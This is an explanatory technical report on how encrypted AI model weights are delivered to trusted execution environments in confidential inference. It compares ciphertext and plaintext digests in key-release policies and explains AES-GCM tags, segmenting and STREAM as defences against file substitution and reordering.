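# Plaintext and ciphertext digests for encrypted model weights in confidential inference

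## How do encrypted weights reach a protected machine, and what can a policy name?

Confidential inference means running an AI model on a machine whose owner cannot read the model, the data that users send to it, or both. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers set during training, and anyone with a readable copy of them can run the model. To run its model on someone else's computers, a company can encrypt the weight file before sending it and release the decryption key only to a protected part of the machine that has proved what software it runs. The policy that governs this exchange can identify the weights by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. It can name the hash of the encrypted file, the decrypted file, or both.

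AI laboratories have mostly protected their best models by keeping them on their own servers and selling access, but some customers will not send their data there. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that customers were asking laboratories to hand over frontier models to run on infrastructure the customers control, including clouds that stay within one country's borders. NVIDIA's vendor page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, says Dell and SpaceXAI already use its hardware to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises.

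### The parties

The model provider owns the weights and encrypts them. It wants to be sure that only software it has approved can read the decrypted weights, and that this software does not copy them anywhere else.

The operator runs the host machines and the storage. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, from its 2026 reference architecture, the other parties rely on the operator to launch the system correctly and keep it available, but do not trust it with unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory. An honest operator also wants this arrangement, because it can host a valuable model without vouching for every administrator, but the design must hold even if the operator is dishonest. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's 2025 white paper, *Confidential Inference Systems*, assumes an attacker who completely controls every machine and storage bucket outside the protected area. Such an attacker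 can copy, damage or replace the encrypted file.

The client sends prompts and receives answers, and wants both kept private. It may also want to know which model is answering, because a service could advertise one model and quietly run a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines protected hardware as one way to check this. In an on-premises deployment, the client and the operator can be the same company, which then has a legitimate interest in knowing which weights it is running but no right to read them.

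The key broker is the service that releases the decryption key. It first needs evidence that the requester is a real protected environment in an approved state. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three places to run the broker: the operator's own cloud key service, a server belonging to the model provider, or the protected environment itself. The cloud key service is the most convenient option but also the most exposed, because an attacker who takes over the provider's cloud account can edit the release policy and decrypt the weights.

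### Hardware that can prove what it runs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor-protected area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or alter through normal control of the machine. The form most relevant here is a "confidential VM", a whole virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the host operating system and the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) never possess the encryption keys. Recent NVIDIA GPUs extend the protected area to the GPU and encrypt the link between it and the processor. NVIDIA's design is not meant to defend against physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like) or vulnerable inference code, and an operator can always switch the machine off.

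Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of what code and configuration a TEE was started with. The signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer, so a remote party can verify the signature without trusting the operator. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the usual terms. An "attester" produces evidence, a "verifier" appraises it, and a "relying party" acts on the result. One of the document's reference use cases is releasing a key for an encrypted machine-learning model. The TEE is the attester and the key broker is the relying party, though the broker may also act as the verifier.

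The main content of an attestation is its measurements, which are hashes of code, configuration or data that the hardware records and reports. Systems often take measurements in layers. Each boot stage hashes the next before starting it, so a change to the kernel shows up in a record made before the kernel runs.

A verifier compares these numbers with reference values, which are the measurements or digests (hash outputs) that a policy expects. Birkholz and colleagues note that other documents call them "known-good values" or "golden measurements". Imran Siddique, of the confidential computing company OPAQUE, demonstrates the comparison in Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. He gave a software key broker a signed policy and two requests, one with the approved measurement of the serving software and one with an altered measurement. The broker released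 a placeholder key to the first request and refused the second. The evidence was synthetic, so the run tested the comparison but not the hardware. Siddique also points out that an approved measurement identifies software but does not make it safe, because an approved program may still contain a function that exports the weights.

### Hashes, keys and tags

A cryptographic hash function H turns a file of any length into a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit (32-byte) digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated one. Some different files must share a digest, since there are more possible files than digests, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. For SHA-256, the generic search takes around 2^128 hash computations. A matching digest is therefore very strong evidence that two files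 are identical. Anyone who can read the whole file can compute its digest without a secret key.

The data key, K, is the symmetric key that encrypts and decrypts the weight file. Providers commonly encrypt, or "wrap", K under a second key, the key encryption key (KEK), which stays inside a key management service. The provider stores the result, W = Wrap(KEK, K), and can leave it next to the encrypted file, since W is useless without KEK. The key management service handles only a few dozen bytes and never receives the weights. A provider can change the KEK by wrapping K under a new one, without re-encrypting the file.

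For the file itself the natural tool is authenticated encryption, which also detects changes made by anyone without the key. Its two operations are

(C, T) = Enc(K, N, A, M)

Dec(K, N, A, C, T) = M, or an error.

M is the plaintext and C the ciphertext. N is the nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. With AES-GCM, a widely used cipher, a repeated nonce lets an observer learn how two plaintexts differ and forge messages. A is the associated data, which stays readable but can't be altered undetected without the key. A provider might put a model name and version number there. T is the authentication tag, typically 16 bytes long. Decryption recomputes the tag and returns an error if it does not match. A valid tag is good evidence that somebody with the data key produced the ciphertext, but it does not by itself show that the plaintext is the model named in the policy.

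### The path of one weight file

A proprietary model with 70 billion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit (2-byte) number, would have 140 GB of weights. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) gives the same figure for an openly available model of that size. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take 35 GB, but they would be a different file with a different digest.

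If its policy will name the plaintext, the provider first hashes the 140 GB of weights. It then generates a random data key and encrypts the weights. AES-GCM can process at most about 68.7 GB under one nonce, so the provider must cut the file into at least three segments, each with its own nonce and tag. It would probably use many more, so that several processor cores can decrypt at once. The resulting file contains the encrypted segments, their nonces and their tags. The provider can hash this file too before sending it to the operator's storage. It then wraps the data key and gives the key broker a release policy.

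The operator now starts a confidential VM from an image the provider built. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the next steps. The verifier sends a fresh random number, or nonce, unrelated to the one used in encryption. Software in the VM gathers signed evidence from the processor and the GPU, along with the VM's measurements, and binds it all to this new nonce so that nobody can replay old evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values. If they match, the key broker releases the key over a secure channel.

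The operator carries the traffic between the broker and the VM, so the data key needs protection on its way to the VM. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the VM creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. The broker unwraps the data key, encrypts it under that public key and sends it back. An operator who relays a genuine VM's attestation to get the data key therefore receives a message that only that VM can open.

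The loader, the program in the VM that prepares the model, then fetches the encrypted file, checks the tags and decrypts the segments inside protected memory. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the processor's TEE encrypts the weights again to send them to the GPU, which decrypts them into a region of its memory that the host cannot access. The weights are therefore readable first in the VM and then on the GPU, and the VM can hash them before sending them on. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also allow for accelerators that receive the original ciphertext and decrypt it themselves. The processor then cannot read the data it passes along, so a plaintext digest has to come from the accelerator.

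### Why attestation at launch does not cover the weights

The attestation that unlocks the key usually does not identify the model. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hardware evidence for a confidential VM normally reflects only the virtual firmware or, in a stricter configuration, the kernel, the initial RAM disk and the kernel's command line as well. It does not cover programs and files that the VM loads afterwards unless another mechanism measures them. Some systems measure more, such as the chain described in NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, where a change to the drivers or the inference server also changes the measurements. But according to the same document, the encrypted weights can be stored in the image, on mounted storage, or on a server from which the VM fetches them after boot. In the last two cases, the file arrives from outside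 the image by a route the operator controls.

The practical reasons for this separation are reuse and file size. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a well-designed loader can serve many models without changing. Two VMs with identical launch measurements can therefore be running different weights. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) is a review draft from the research organisation MITRE and two companies. It rejects hashing weights at boot because the files can exceed 100 GB and the delay would be unacceptable. Instead, it treats weights as data, to be checked by authenticated encryption during decryption. Its objection is to the delay at boot, so it does not rule out software that hashes the weights as it loads them.

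Some hardware gives such software a place to record the result. On Intel's TDX, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, one register holds the measurement of the initial firmware and a set of runtime registers holds the rest of the boot chain. Users can extend one of the runtime registers with their own measurements. Extending a register replaces its value with a hash of the old value joined to the new measurement, so later software can add to the record but cannot erase it. A loader could add the digest of the weights this way, and a later attestation would include it. The processor would be signing a value supplied by the loader without having read the weights, so the evidence would be only as reliable as the loader. The launch measurement still matters because it lets a verifier establish that the program hashing the weights is the one the provider approved.

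### The three policies

Write C for the complete encrypted file as stored, with its nonces and tags, and M for the decrypted weights. A policy has two possible digests to name:

ciphertext digest = H(C)

plaintext digest = H(M)

A policy that names only the ciphertext digest accepts one particular encrypted file. Checking a file against the digest requires the stored bytes and the expected digest, but no key. If the provider encrypts the same weights again with a new data key, the ciphertext changes and the policy needs a new reference value.

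A policy that names only the plaintext digest accepts one particular set of weights, however they were encrypted. Computing that digest requires the decrypted weights, so software inside the TEE normally does this after shipping. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that hashes the weights once at startup and includes the digest in its attestations, where a verifier can compare it with the expected value. For some systems, the plaintext digest is the only one available in advance. In the protocol of *Attestable Audits* (2025), a method for running safety benchmarks on a confidential model, the TEE first creates a key pair and attests to it. The developer then encrypts the model for that TEE, which decrypts it, hashes it and attests to the hash. The ciphertext does not exist when the machine starts, so a policy written beforehand cannot name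 its digest.

A policy can also name both digests and require both to match. For the 140 GB example, the two SHA-256 values total 64 bytes. One is for checking the encrypted file the operator supplies, and the other is for checking the decrypted weights.

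## What does each digest prove, and when can it be checked?

A matching ciphertext digest identifies one encrypted file, and a matching plaintext digest identifies one set of weights. Anything else a match proves depends on who recorded the expected digest and which key decrypts the file.

### What a match proves

With C again standing for the complete encrypted file, and no associated data, encryption and decryption reduce to

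C = Enc(K, N, M)

M = Dec(K, C)

If a loader receives a file C′ and finds that H(C′) = H(C), it can conclude that C′ = C. Decryption is deterministic, so with the right key K the loader will recover exactly M.

A ciphertext match is enough for the model provider to identify the weights, because the provider encrypted M, recorded the digest and knows which key the loader will receive. Everyone else has to trust the provider about what the file contains. With some ciphers, a dishonest provider could build one file that decrypts to different models under different keys.

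A plaintext match, H(M′) = H(M), shows that M′ = M regardless of who encrypted the file or how. It is no evidence that the weights stayed secret on their way to the loader, because weights read from an unencrypted disk have the same plaintext digest as weights decrypted inside a TEE.

The difficulty of faking a matching digest depends on who is cheating. An operator who wants to substitute a file must match a digest that somebody else has already fixed, which takes around 2^256 brute-force attempts for SHA-256. A dishonest provider can choose both files and look for any pair with the same digest, which takes around 2^128 attempts. Both attacks are far out of reach for SHA-256, but the second has been practical against the older SHA-1 since 2017, so a policy should not use SHA-1.

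Both digests identify bytes, so converting the weights to another file format, or editing a description in the file's header, changes H(M) even if every number in the model stays the same. The correct bytes can also be loaded without affecting the answers. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a service that combines a public base model with a private "LoRA adapter", a small set of extra weights that specialises the base model for one task. The software multiplies the adapter's contribution by a scale, normally 2. If the scale were 0, the service would load an adapter with the correct digest but answer as if the adapter were absent. Li, Ma and Yan therefore fixed the scale in the approved software and tested separately whether the adapter changed the output.

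### Encrypting the same weights twice

AES-GCM uses the key and nonce to generate a long stream of random-looking bits, S(K, N). It then combines this stream with the weights by XOR, written ⊕, which flips each bit of the weights wherever the stream has a 1. Leaving out the tags, two encryptions of the same weights are

C₁ = M ⊕ S(K₁, N₁)

C₂ = M ⊕ S(K₂, N₂)

Encrypting the same weights M with a new key or nonce uses an unrelated keystream, so the ciphertexts C₁ and C₂ differ, and so do their digests. Applying each file's keystream again reverses the bit flips and recovers M, so the plaintext digest H(M) stays the same.

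The draft internet standard *Encrypted Payloads in SUIT Manifests* (Tschofenig, Housley and colleagues, 2025) gives two encryptions of the 30-byte sentence "This is a real firmware image." AES-GCM produces 46 bytes beginning 758C4B7B in hexadecimal, the last 16 of which are the authentication tag. AES-CTR, which adds no tag, is used with a different key and produces 30 bytes beginning 2BB8DB52. The encrypted files have different digests, but both decrypt to the same sentence, so their plaintext digest is the same.

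The example also includes two ways of delivering the AES-GCM data key, one under a secret shared with the recipient and one using the recipient's public key. The encrypted payload is identical in both cases because the data key and nonce are the same. A model provider can likewise replace its key encryption key without changing H(C), as long as it stores the wrapped data key outside the file it hashes.

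| Change | Ciphertext digest | Plaintext digest |
|---|---|---|
| New data key | Changes | Same |
| New nonces, same data key | Changes | Same |
| Different segment size | Changes | Same |
| New associated data, such as a version label | Changes, because the tags change | Same |
| New key encryption key, wrapped key stored separately | Same | Same |
| Fine-tuning, lower precision or a new file format | Changes | Changes |

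The number of ciphertext digests a provider has to manage depends on how it assigns data keys. Tschofenig and colleagues recommend either encrypting the payload once and wrapping its data key separately for each recipient, or encrypting the payload again with a new data key for each recipient. For a provider with 20 customers, the first method produces one ciphertext digest, while the second produces 20, plus another 20 each time the provider replaces all the data keys. One plaintext digest covers every copy under either method.

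### The order of events

The provider can compute both digests before shipping anything. Anyone who receives the encrypted file can check H(C) immediately, but H(M) can't be checked until the key has reached the TEE and the loader has decrypted the weights.

A key broker cannot require a freshly computed plaintext digest before releasing the key, because the TEE needs the key to decrypt the weights and compute that digest. The broker can instead require an approved loader that already holds the expected digest and will compare it with the digest of the decrypted weights.

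In Li and colleagues' design, the adapter's owner releases the key only if the attestation is genuine, the platform is in an acceptable state, the application is the approved one, and the evidence belongs to the current connection. None of these conditions requires the decrypted adapter. The encrypted package carries the expected plaintext digest as associated data. After decrypting the package, the service checks the adapter's identity and the layout of its 392 matrices. The service refuses to run prompts until the model is ready.

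A failed plaintext check therefore comes too late to withhold the key, but early enough to protect the client. The harm to the provider is also limited if the loader behaves as approved, because only that loader has received the key, and it stops when it finds the mismatch. In the *Attestable Audits* protocol, the TEE that will answer prompts first hashes the decrypted model and compares the result with the hash from an earlier safety audit. If the hashes differ, the TEE aborts before the user has sent a prompt.

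The ciphertext digest can be a condition for key release only if the encrypted weights arrive before the protected environment requests the key. In the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the environment can already hold the encrypted weights when it makes that request, so the loader could hash them and include the digest. In the order Red Hat describes, the protected environment may fetch the encrypted weights only after attestation succeeds. The digest of the fetched file cannot be part of that attestation, though the loader can still check it before decrypting.

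The loader also has to copy the file into protected memory, then hash and decrypt that same copy. Otherwise, an operator who controls the storage could supply the right file for the check and a different one for decryption.

Model files can similarly change between being checked and being run. Li and colleagues compared two loaders that both verified the digests of the public base model's files. One built the model directly from the bytes it had checked. The other passed the files' location to the inference software, which opened them again. In 96 processes, the researchers replaced files before or after the check. The first loader was protected against replacement after the check, but the second could load the substitute. Both methods are safe if the files are on a read-only image.

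### Who can do the checking

Anyone who holds the encrypted file, including the operator, a storage company or the customer, can compute its digest. An operator can use the digest to find a damaged transfer or an outdated copy without asking for anything confidential. Two sites can also compare digests to confirm that they hold the same encrypted file, but if their files differ, they cannot tell from the ciphertext digests whether the models inside are the same.

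For a closed model, normally only the provider and the TEE can compute the plaintext digest, so everyone else depends on a digest that a TEE has attested to. Tschofenig and colleagues point out the same difficulty for companies that search firmware for known vulnerabilities. These companies need either the plaintext before encryption or authorisation to decrypt the payload.

An attested plaintext digest is useful even to someone who never sees the weights in the TEE, if they know what value to expect. If a service claims to run an open model, a client can download the published files, hash them and compare the result with the attested digest. The digest of the service's encrypted copy would not help, because without the key the client cannot check that the copy decrypts to the published files.

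This comparison only works if the service loads the files in their published form. Li and colleagues ran the public model Qwen3-0.6B with its weights reduced to 4 bits, so a client would need the digest of the converted files. *Attestable Audits* links an original model to its lower-precision version by having a TEE do the conversion and attest to both hashes. Anyone who recognises the original hash then has evidence that the converted model came from the original.

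A regulator could use the plaintext digest to check that a machine runs the version it approved. Trzupek's *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence* gives the example of an MRI scanner with an AI diagnostic model. The vendor records a SHA-256 hash of the weights before encrypting them. The scanner's attestation includes the model's hash, and the regulator checks that it matches the hash of the cleared version. If the vendor encrypts the model separately for each hospital, the regulator still needs only one plaintext digest. With ciphertext digests, it would need one per hospital and the vendor's assurance that all the files contain the same model.

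Trzupek works for DigiCert, which sells an attestation service, and the slides include no example of a regulator using this method. According to the slides, the industry has standard formats for publishing firmware reference values but still needs them for weights and adapters.

The regulator must also know that the hash on its list belongs to the model that was tested. In *Attestable Audits*, a TEE runs the tests and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, test code and test data to the result. The provider later encrypts the model again for the TEE that serves users. This produces a new ciphertext, but the plaintext hash stays the same and connects the service to the audit. The paper tests this method on a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, using CPUs in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, at about 22 times the cost of running the model on a GPU.

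### How the SUIT draft chooses a check

Engineers who send encrypted firmware to small devices face the same choice between digests. The Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force has a "manifest" format for metadata that tells a device what to install and where to get it. A signature or a similar code protects the manifest. Tschofenig and colleagues extend it to encrypted payloads. They started with firmware but now list machine learning models among the uses.

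By August 2026, version 26 of their draft, from December 2025, had not become an RFC, the form in which the IETF publishes its standards. IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)*, a list of the group's documents whose newest entry is dated 10 August 2026, shows the draft in the queue for final editing and publication. It was held up because a document it depends on was waiting for another. The basic manifest format, described in *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026), was in the same queue and also had a missing reference.

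A manifest can contain the encrypted payload or leave it "detached", meaning stored elsewhere. The manifest's signature does not cover a detached payload, so Tschofenig and colleagues require the manifest to include a hash of the "encrypted and/or plaintext payload". A 140 GB weight file would almost certainly be detached. They describe three ways to check a payload:

- **Before decryption:** The device downloads the encrypted file, hashes it and compares the result with H(C). It decrypts the file only if they match.
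- **During decryption:** If the payload uses authenticated encryption, the device checks the authentication tag.
- **After decryption:** The device hashes the decrypted payload and compares the result with H(M).

The manifest uses the same digest field for the first and last of these checks, and its commands determine which file the device hashes. The two checks are easy to confuse. The source's own example of a check before decryption correctly labels the digest as that of the encrypted payload, but a comment next to the check describes it as checking the decrypted payload. A policy for weights would be clearer with a separate, named field for each digest.

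If a small device checks the hash after decryption, the new firmware may already have replaced the old. The paper describes a workaround called "dummy decrypt": the device decrypts the firmware piece by piece just to compute the hash, then decrypts it again to install it. This advice applies only to firmware on microcontrollers. A TEE with enough memory for the whole model can decrypt once and wait for the hash to match before using the weights.

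To choose among the checks, the authors ask three questions:

1. How does the payload arrive? If it is part of the manifest's own content, the manifest's signature already covers it and the device needs no further check. If the device fetches it separately, go on to question 2.
2. Are battery exhaustion attacks a concern? If so, check the encrypted payload before decrypting it. If not, go on to question 3.
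3. Does the payload use authenticated encryption? If so, the tag is enough and the device needs no further check. If not, check either before or after decryption. The authors recommend checking before, especially with AES-CTR.

In a battery exhaustion attack, an attacker replaces the payload with a wrong one, and the device uses energy decrypting it and writing it to flash memory. A later check stops the device from starting the bad firmware, but only after the energy has been used. The attack works only if the connection to the distributor is unprotected or the attacker has taken over the distributor. Checking the ciphertext digest H(C) first lets the device reject the file before decrypting it or writing it to flash. It also prevents attacks in which someone sends altered ciphertexts and learns about the plaintext from how the device reacts to decrypting them.

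A server could waste time decrypting and loading a wrong 140 GB file. How much depends on the kind of error. If the file consists of separately authenticated segments, decryption stops at the first damaged one. But an older model that the provider encrypted under the same key would pass every tag check, so the loader might process the whole file before finding the mistake. Checking H(C) first would detect the old file before decryption, although the loader would still have to read and hash all of it.

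Under the three questions, a typical weight file, which is detached and encrypted with AES-GCM, needs a digest check only if wasted work is a concern. This is in tension with the paper's rule that the manifest for a detached payload must include a digest. In one of the paper's complete examples, the manifest for an AES-GCM payload fetched from a separate address gives the file's size but no digest. The three questions cover whether a payload arrived intact, so a provider or regulator who wants to know which model arrived needs a digest for that purpose.

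A firmware author often does not know which devices will receive an update, so a distributor encrypts it for them. In current practice the distributor also signs a new manifest, which lets it install any software on those devices. In their draft, Tschofenig and colleagues recommend that the author sign a manifest containing the plaintext digest, and that the distributor add an outer manifest with the encryption details, signed with its own key. An attacker who takes over the distributor can then still encrypt a modified payload and give it a valid tag, but the device will detect that the decrypted payload does not match the author's digest.

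The author has to sign H(M) in this arrangement, because H(C) does not exist until the distributor chooses a key and encrypts the payload. An AI company could use the same method to let regional partners encrypt its model for each customer. The company would sign one plaintext digest, and any different model a partner substituted would fail the check. The company would still have to trust each partner to keep the weights secret, because the partner needs the plaintext weights to encrypt them.

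## Is a valid authentication tag enough evidence that the weights are intact?

A valid tag shows that nobody without the data key has altered the encrypted weights. It does not show that they are the weights a policy names, because anyone with the key can create a valid tag for any file.

### How AES-GCM computes and checks a tag

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published the standard for AES-GCM in 2007. AES on its own turns one 16-byte block into another under a key K, written here as AES_K. With the usual 12-byte nonce N, encryption takes six steps:

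1. Encrypt a block of zeros to get a secret value, h = AES_K(0), called the hash subkey.
2. Attach a 32-bit counter to the nonce, and set aside counter value 1 for the tag.
3. Encrypt the nonce with counter values 2, 3, 4 and so on to produce the keystream. XOR it with the weights M to get the ciphertext C.
4. Cut the associated data A and the ciphertext C into 16-byte blocks, padding with zeros where needed. Add a final block that states their lengths. Call the blocks X₁ to Xₙ.
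5. Combine the blocks with the hash subkey: S = X₁·h^n ⊕ X₂·h^(n−1) ⊕ … ⊕ Xₙ·h
6. Mask the result to get the tag: T = S ⊕ AES_K(N, 1)

The dot stands for multiplication in a finite field with 2^128 elements, where the product of two 16-byte blocks is another 16-byte block and addition is XOR.

To check a tag, the loader recomputes it from the nonce, associated data and ciphertext it received, then compares the result with T. The formula uses the ciphertext rather than the weights, so the loader can check the tag before it decrypts anything. The check still requires the key, so the operator and the storage company cannot do it.

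Now suppose an operator changes the ciphertext, keeps its length, and also changes the tag. Write D₁ to Dₙ for the differences between the old and new blocks, and D_T for the difference between the tags. The forgery passes only if

D₁·h^n ⊕ D₂·h^(n−1) ⊕ … ⊕ Dₙ·h = D_T

At most n of the 2^128 possible values of h solve this equation. The operator does not know h, so one attempt succeeds with probability roughly n/2^128. Longer messages are therefore easier to forge.

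Günther et al. (2026), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, give a bound that covers repeated attempts:

probability of a forgery ≤ 2·v·(L + 1)/2^128

v is the number of attempts and L is the length of the longest message in 16-byte blocks, including associated data. The bound applies to a single key with full 16-byte tags and 12-byte nonces that never repeat. It also assumes that AES behaves like a random permutation and that the total number of blocks processed, messages and forgery attempts is below 2^64. A provider with a separate key for each customer needs the multi-key bounds that Günther et al. give in the same document.

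For a 1 MiB message, L is 65,536, so a single attempt has at most about a 2^-111 chance of success. A trillion attempts would raise this to about 2^-71. The attacker can't test guesses privately because only a loader with the key can check a tag. NIST recommends monitoring failed checks and limiting them if necessary. An operator can restart a VM and try again, so it is better to keep the count in the key broker than in the loader.

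The standard also allows tags as short as 4 bytes. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) announces that a revision will remove tags shorter than 12 bytes. A model provider has no reason to shorten its tags, since 16 bytes is negligible compared with the size of a large piece of a weight file.

If a provider encrypts two different pieces of a model with the same key and nonce, an operator who has both ciphertexts can probably work out h. The operator can then make valid tags for altered ciphertexts and, if it knows the original plaintext, choose what they decrypt to. To keep repeated nonces unlikely, NIST limits a key with random nonces to 2^32 encryptions.

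### What the tag proves, and to whom

If the key stays secret and nonces do not repeat, a valid tag is strong evidence that someone who held the key produced this ciphertext with this nonce and associated data. The tag does not identify that person, the time of encryption or the model. A failed check proves that at least one of the inputs is not authentic.

The same key creates and checks tags, so a TEE that has received the data key could have made the tag itself. The tag therefore cannot prove to a client or regulator that the weights came from the provider.

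Nor does a tag work as a fingerprint of the weights. Somebody who knows the key also knows h, so they can encrypt a different model, leave one block free, and solve the equation in step 5 for the value of that block that gives the original tag. The free block decrypts to 16 arbitrary bytes, the space of eight 16-bit weights, and the rest of the model can be anything. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256. (Whether one ciphertext can also decrypt validly under two different keys is the separate problem of key commitment.)

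### Four ways to change the model

If an operator flips a single bit of the ciphertext, the tag check will almost certainly fail. The flip changes one block, which changes S by the difference in that block multiplied by a power of h. That product is zero only if h is zero, which has a probability of about 2^-128. The check detects accidental damage to one block during a transfer for the same reason.

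If versions 6 and 7 of a model are encrypted with the same data key, an operator can supply version 6 in place of version 7 and its authentication tag will still verify. The operator might do this by mistake, or because version 6 lacks a restriction that the provider added later.

NIST notes that GCM does not prevent such replays and suggests that the receiver check for repeated nonces or that the sender put a message number or timestamp in the associated data. Checking for repeated nonces does not help a newly started VM, because the operator could roll back any record it has of earlier sessions. A version number in the associated data helps only if the loader has a trusted policy that requires version 7.

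The provider could also use a new data key for every version. Version 6 would then fail authentication under the key for version 7, unless the operator also supplied the old wrapped key and the key service unwrapped it. To prevent that, either the provider has to retire the old key or the policy has to specify the current version. A digest of version 7 in the policy rules out version 6 whether or not the old key has been retired.

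A valid authentication tag does not protect against a distributor who is allowed to encrypt the weights, such as a regional partner, because the distributor can alter them before encrypting them.

Tschofenig and colleagues give conflicting guidance on this case. They treat the tag as sufficient in their three questions for choosing a check, but their defence against an attacker who has taken over a distributor depends on a digest. The advice to skip the digest is sound against an attacker on the network who has no key, but following it in a system with a separate distributor would remove the check that protects the device from that distributor.

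Every recipient of a symmetric data key can encrypt with it, not just the distributor. If a provider sends the same encrypted file and data key to 20 customers, an attacker who extracts the key from one customer's TEE can prepare an altered model that the other 19 would accept. Similarly, Tschofenig and colleagues strongly discourage sharing one key encryption key among all recipients, because whoever obtains it can send payloads to every device.

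A digital signature avoids this problem, because the public key that verifies a signature cannot create one. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) uses both mechanisms in a design for small devices. The model's distributor encrypts the model with AES-GCM and signs it, and a program in the TEE verifies the signature before decrypting. An attacker with the AES key could encrypt a different model but could not sign it. An old signed model would still pass, so a signature also needs a version check.

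In the last case, the attacker needs no secret. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the operator relays the VM's attestation and can read the temporary public key in it. The operator could choose its own data key, encrypt its own model with it, and wrap the data key with that public key. Unless the loader checks where the wrapped key came from, it will find every tag valid and load the operator's model. The provider's weights stay secret because the operator never learns the real data key, but the client gets answers from the wrong model inside a genuine TEE.

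Public-key wrapping does not normally identify the sender. In the method of Tschofenig and colleagues, the sender uses a temporary key pair and leaves the identity fields empty, so the device must rely on the manifest's signature. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) proposes a chip that decrypts weights as the AI accelerator reads them. The developer encrypts the model's key and a hash identifying the approved application together under the chip's public key. An attacker cannot edit this package undetected, but the package is unsigned, so anyone with the public key and the application's hash could make a new one for their own key and model.

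Red Hat's *Confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (2026) describes the same attack on a VM's disk. The attacker obtains a public key from the VM's virtual security chip, encrypts a disk with a key they know, and locks that key to the chip. The VM unlocks the disk as usual, and the attacker can read everything the VM writes to it. Red Hat proposes that the system that creates the disk key sign evidence about the key and the source image. For weights, the broker could sign the wrapped data key, or the loader could compare the decrypted model's digest with one from a source the operator cannot change.

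### Why a large file needs segments

GCM can encrypt at most about 68.7 GB per message because its block counter is 32 bits long. Two of the 2^32 counter values are unavailable for data, which leaves 2^32 − 2 blocks of 16 bytes, or 32 bytes less than 64 GiB.

If the 140 GB model were split into only three messages, the minimum, each would have a single tag, so the loader would have to read tens of gigabytes before it could verify any of them. Smaller segments let it check each piece before decrypting it. NIST's planned revision includes a wider version of GCM with a 64-bit block counter, which could fit the whole model in one message, but the loader would then have to read all 140 GB before it could verify any of it.

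Suppose instead that the provider uses segments of 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes). The model fills 133,514 segments, and the remaining 423,936 bytes go into one more. The 133,515 tags, at 16 bytes each, take up about 2.1 MB, or 0.0015% of the file.

Simply encrypting each segment as a separate GCM message protects the segments' contents but not their arrangement. Hoang and Shen (2020) point out in *Security of Streaming Encryption in Google's Tink Library* that an attacker can drop or reorder segments without detection. For example, the operator could move segment 20, along with its nonce and tag, to position 10. The loader would find the tag valid and put the wrong weights in that part of the model.

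A subtler problem is mixing versions of a model. Two versions with the same architecture usually have the same layout, so segment 10 holds the same part of the network in both. If the provider encrypted them under one key, the operator could combine layers from version 6 with layers from version 7. The provider would have encrypted every byte, but nobody would have tested the resulting model.

### How STREAM fixes the order

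Hoang, Reyhanitabar and colleagues (2018), in *Online Authenticated-Encryption and its Nonce-Reuse Misuse-Resistance*, introduced a construction called STREAM that prevents these rearrangements. It builds the nonce of each segment from the segment's position:

nonce of segment i = (P, i, a)

P is a prefix that stays the same throughout the file, i is the segment number, and a is 1 for the last segment and 0 otherwise. The loader computes i and a itself rather than reading them from the file. In Google's Tink, a cryptography library, P takes 7 bytes, i takes 4 and a takes 1, which together fill GCM's 12-byte nonce.

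In the 140 GB example, the provider encrypts segment 20 with the nonce (P, 20, 0). If the operator moves it to position 10, the loader checks it with (P, 10, 0) and the tag fails. If the operator cuts the file off after segment 100,000, the loader treats that segment as the last one and checks it with (P, 100000, 1). The provider encrypted it with (P, 100000, 0), so the tag fails again.

A random 7-byte prefix is short enough to repeat by chance once somebody has encrypted a few hundred million files under one key. Tink therefore also picks a random 16-byte salt for each file and derives a new key from the main key and the salt. Hoang and Shen proved that this scheme is secure if GCM and the key derivation are secure. The salt also prevents mixing versions, since a segment from version 6 fails authentication under the key derived for version 7. But every tag will still pass if the operator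 supplies all of version 6 with its own salt and prefix.

The table assumes that both versions use the same main key and that the digest comes from the provider.

| Change | Separate GCM segments | STREAM | Digest of the whole file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator flips a bit | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Operator reorders or removes segments | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Operator mixes in segments of an older version | Passes | Fails | Fails |
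| Operator supplies the whole older version | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Someone with the key encrypts another model | Passes | Passes | Fails |

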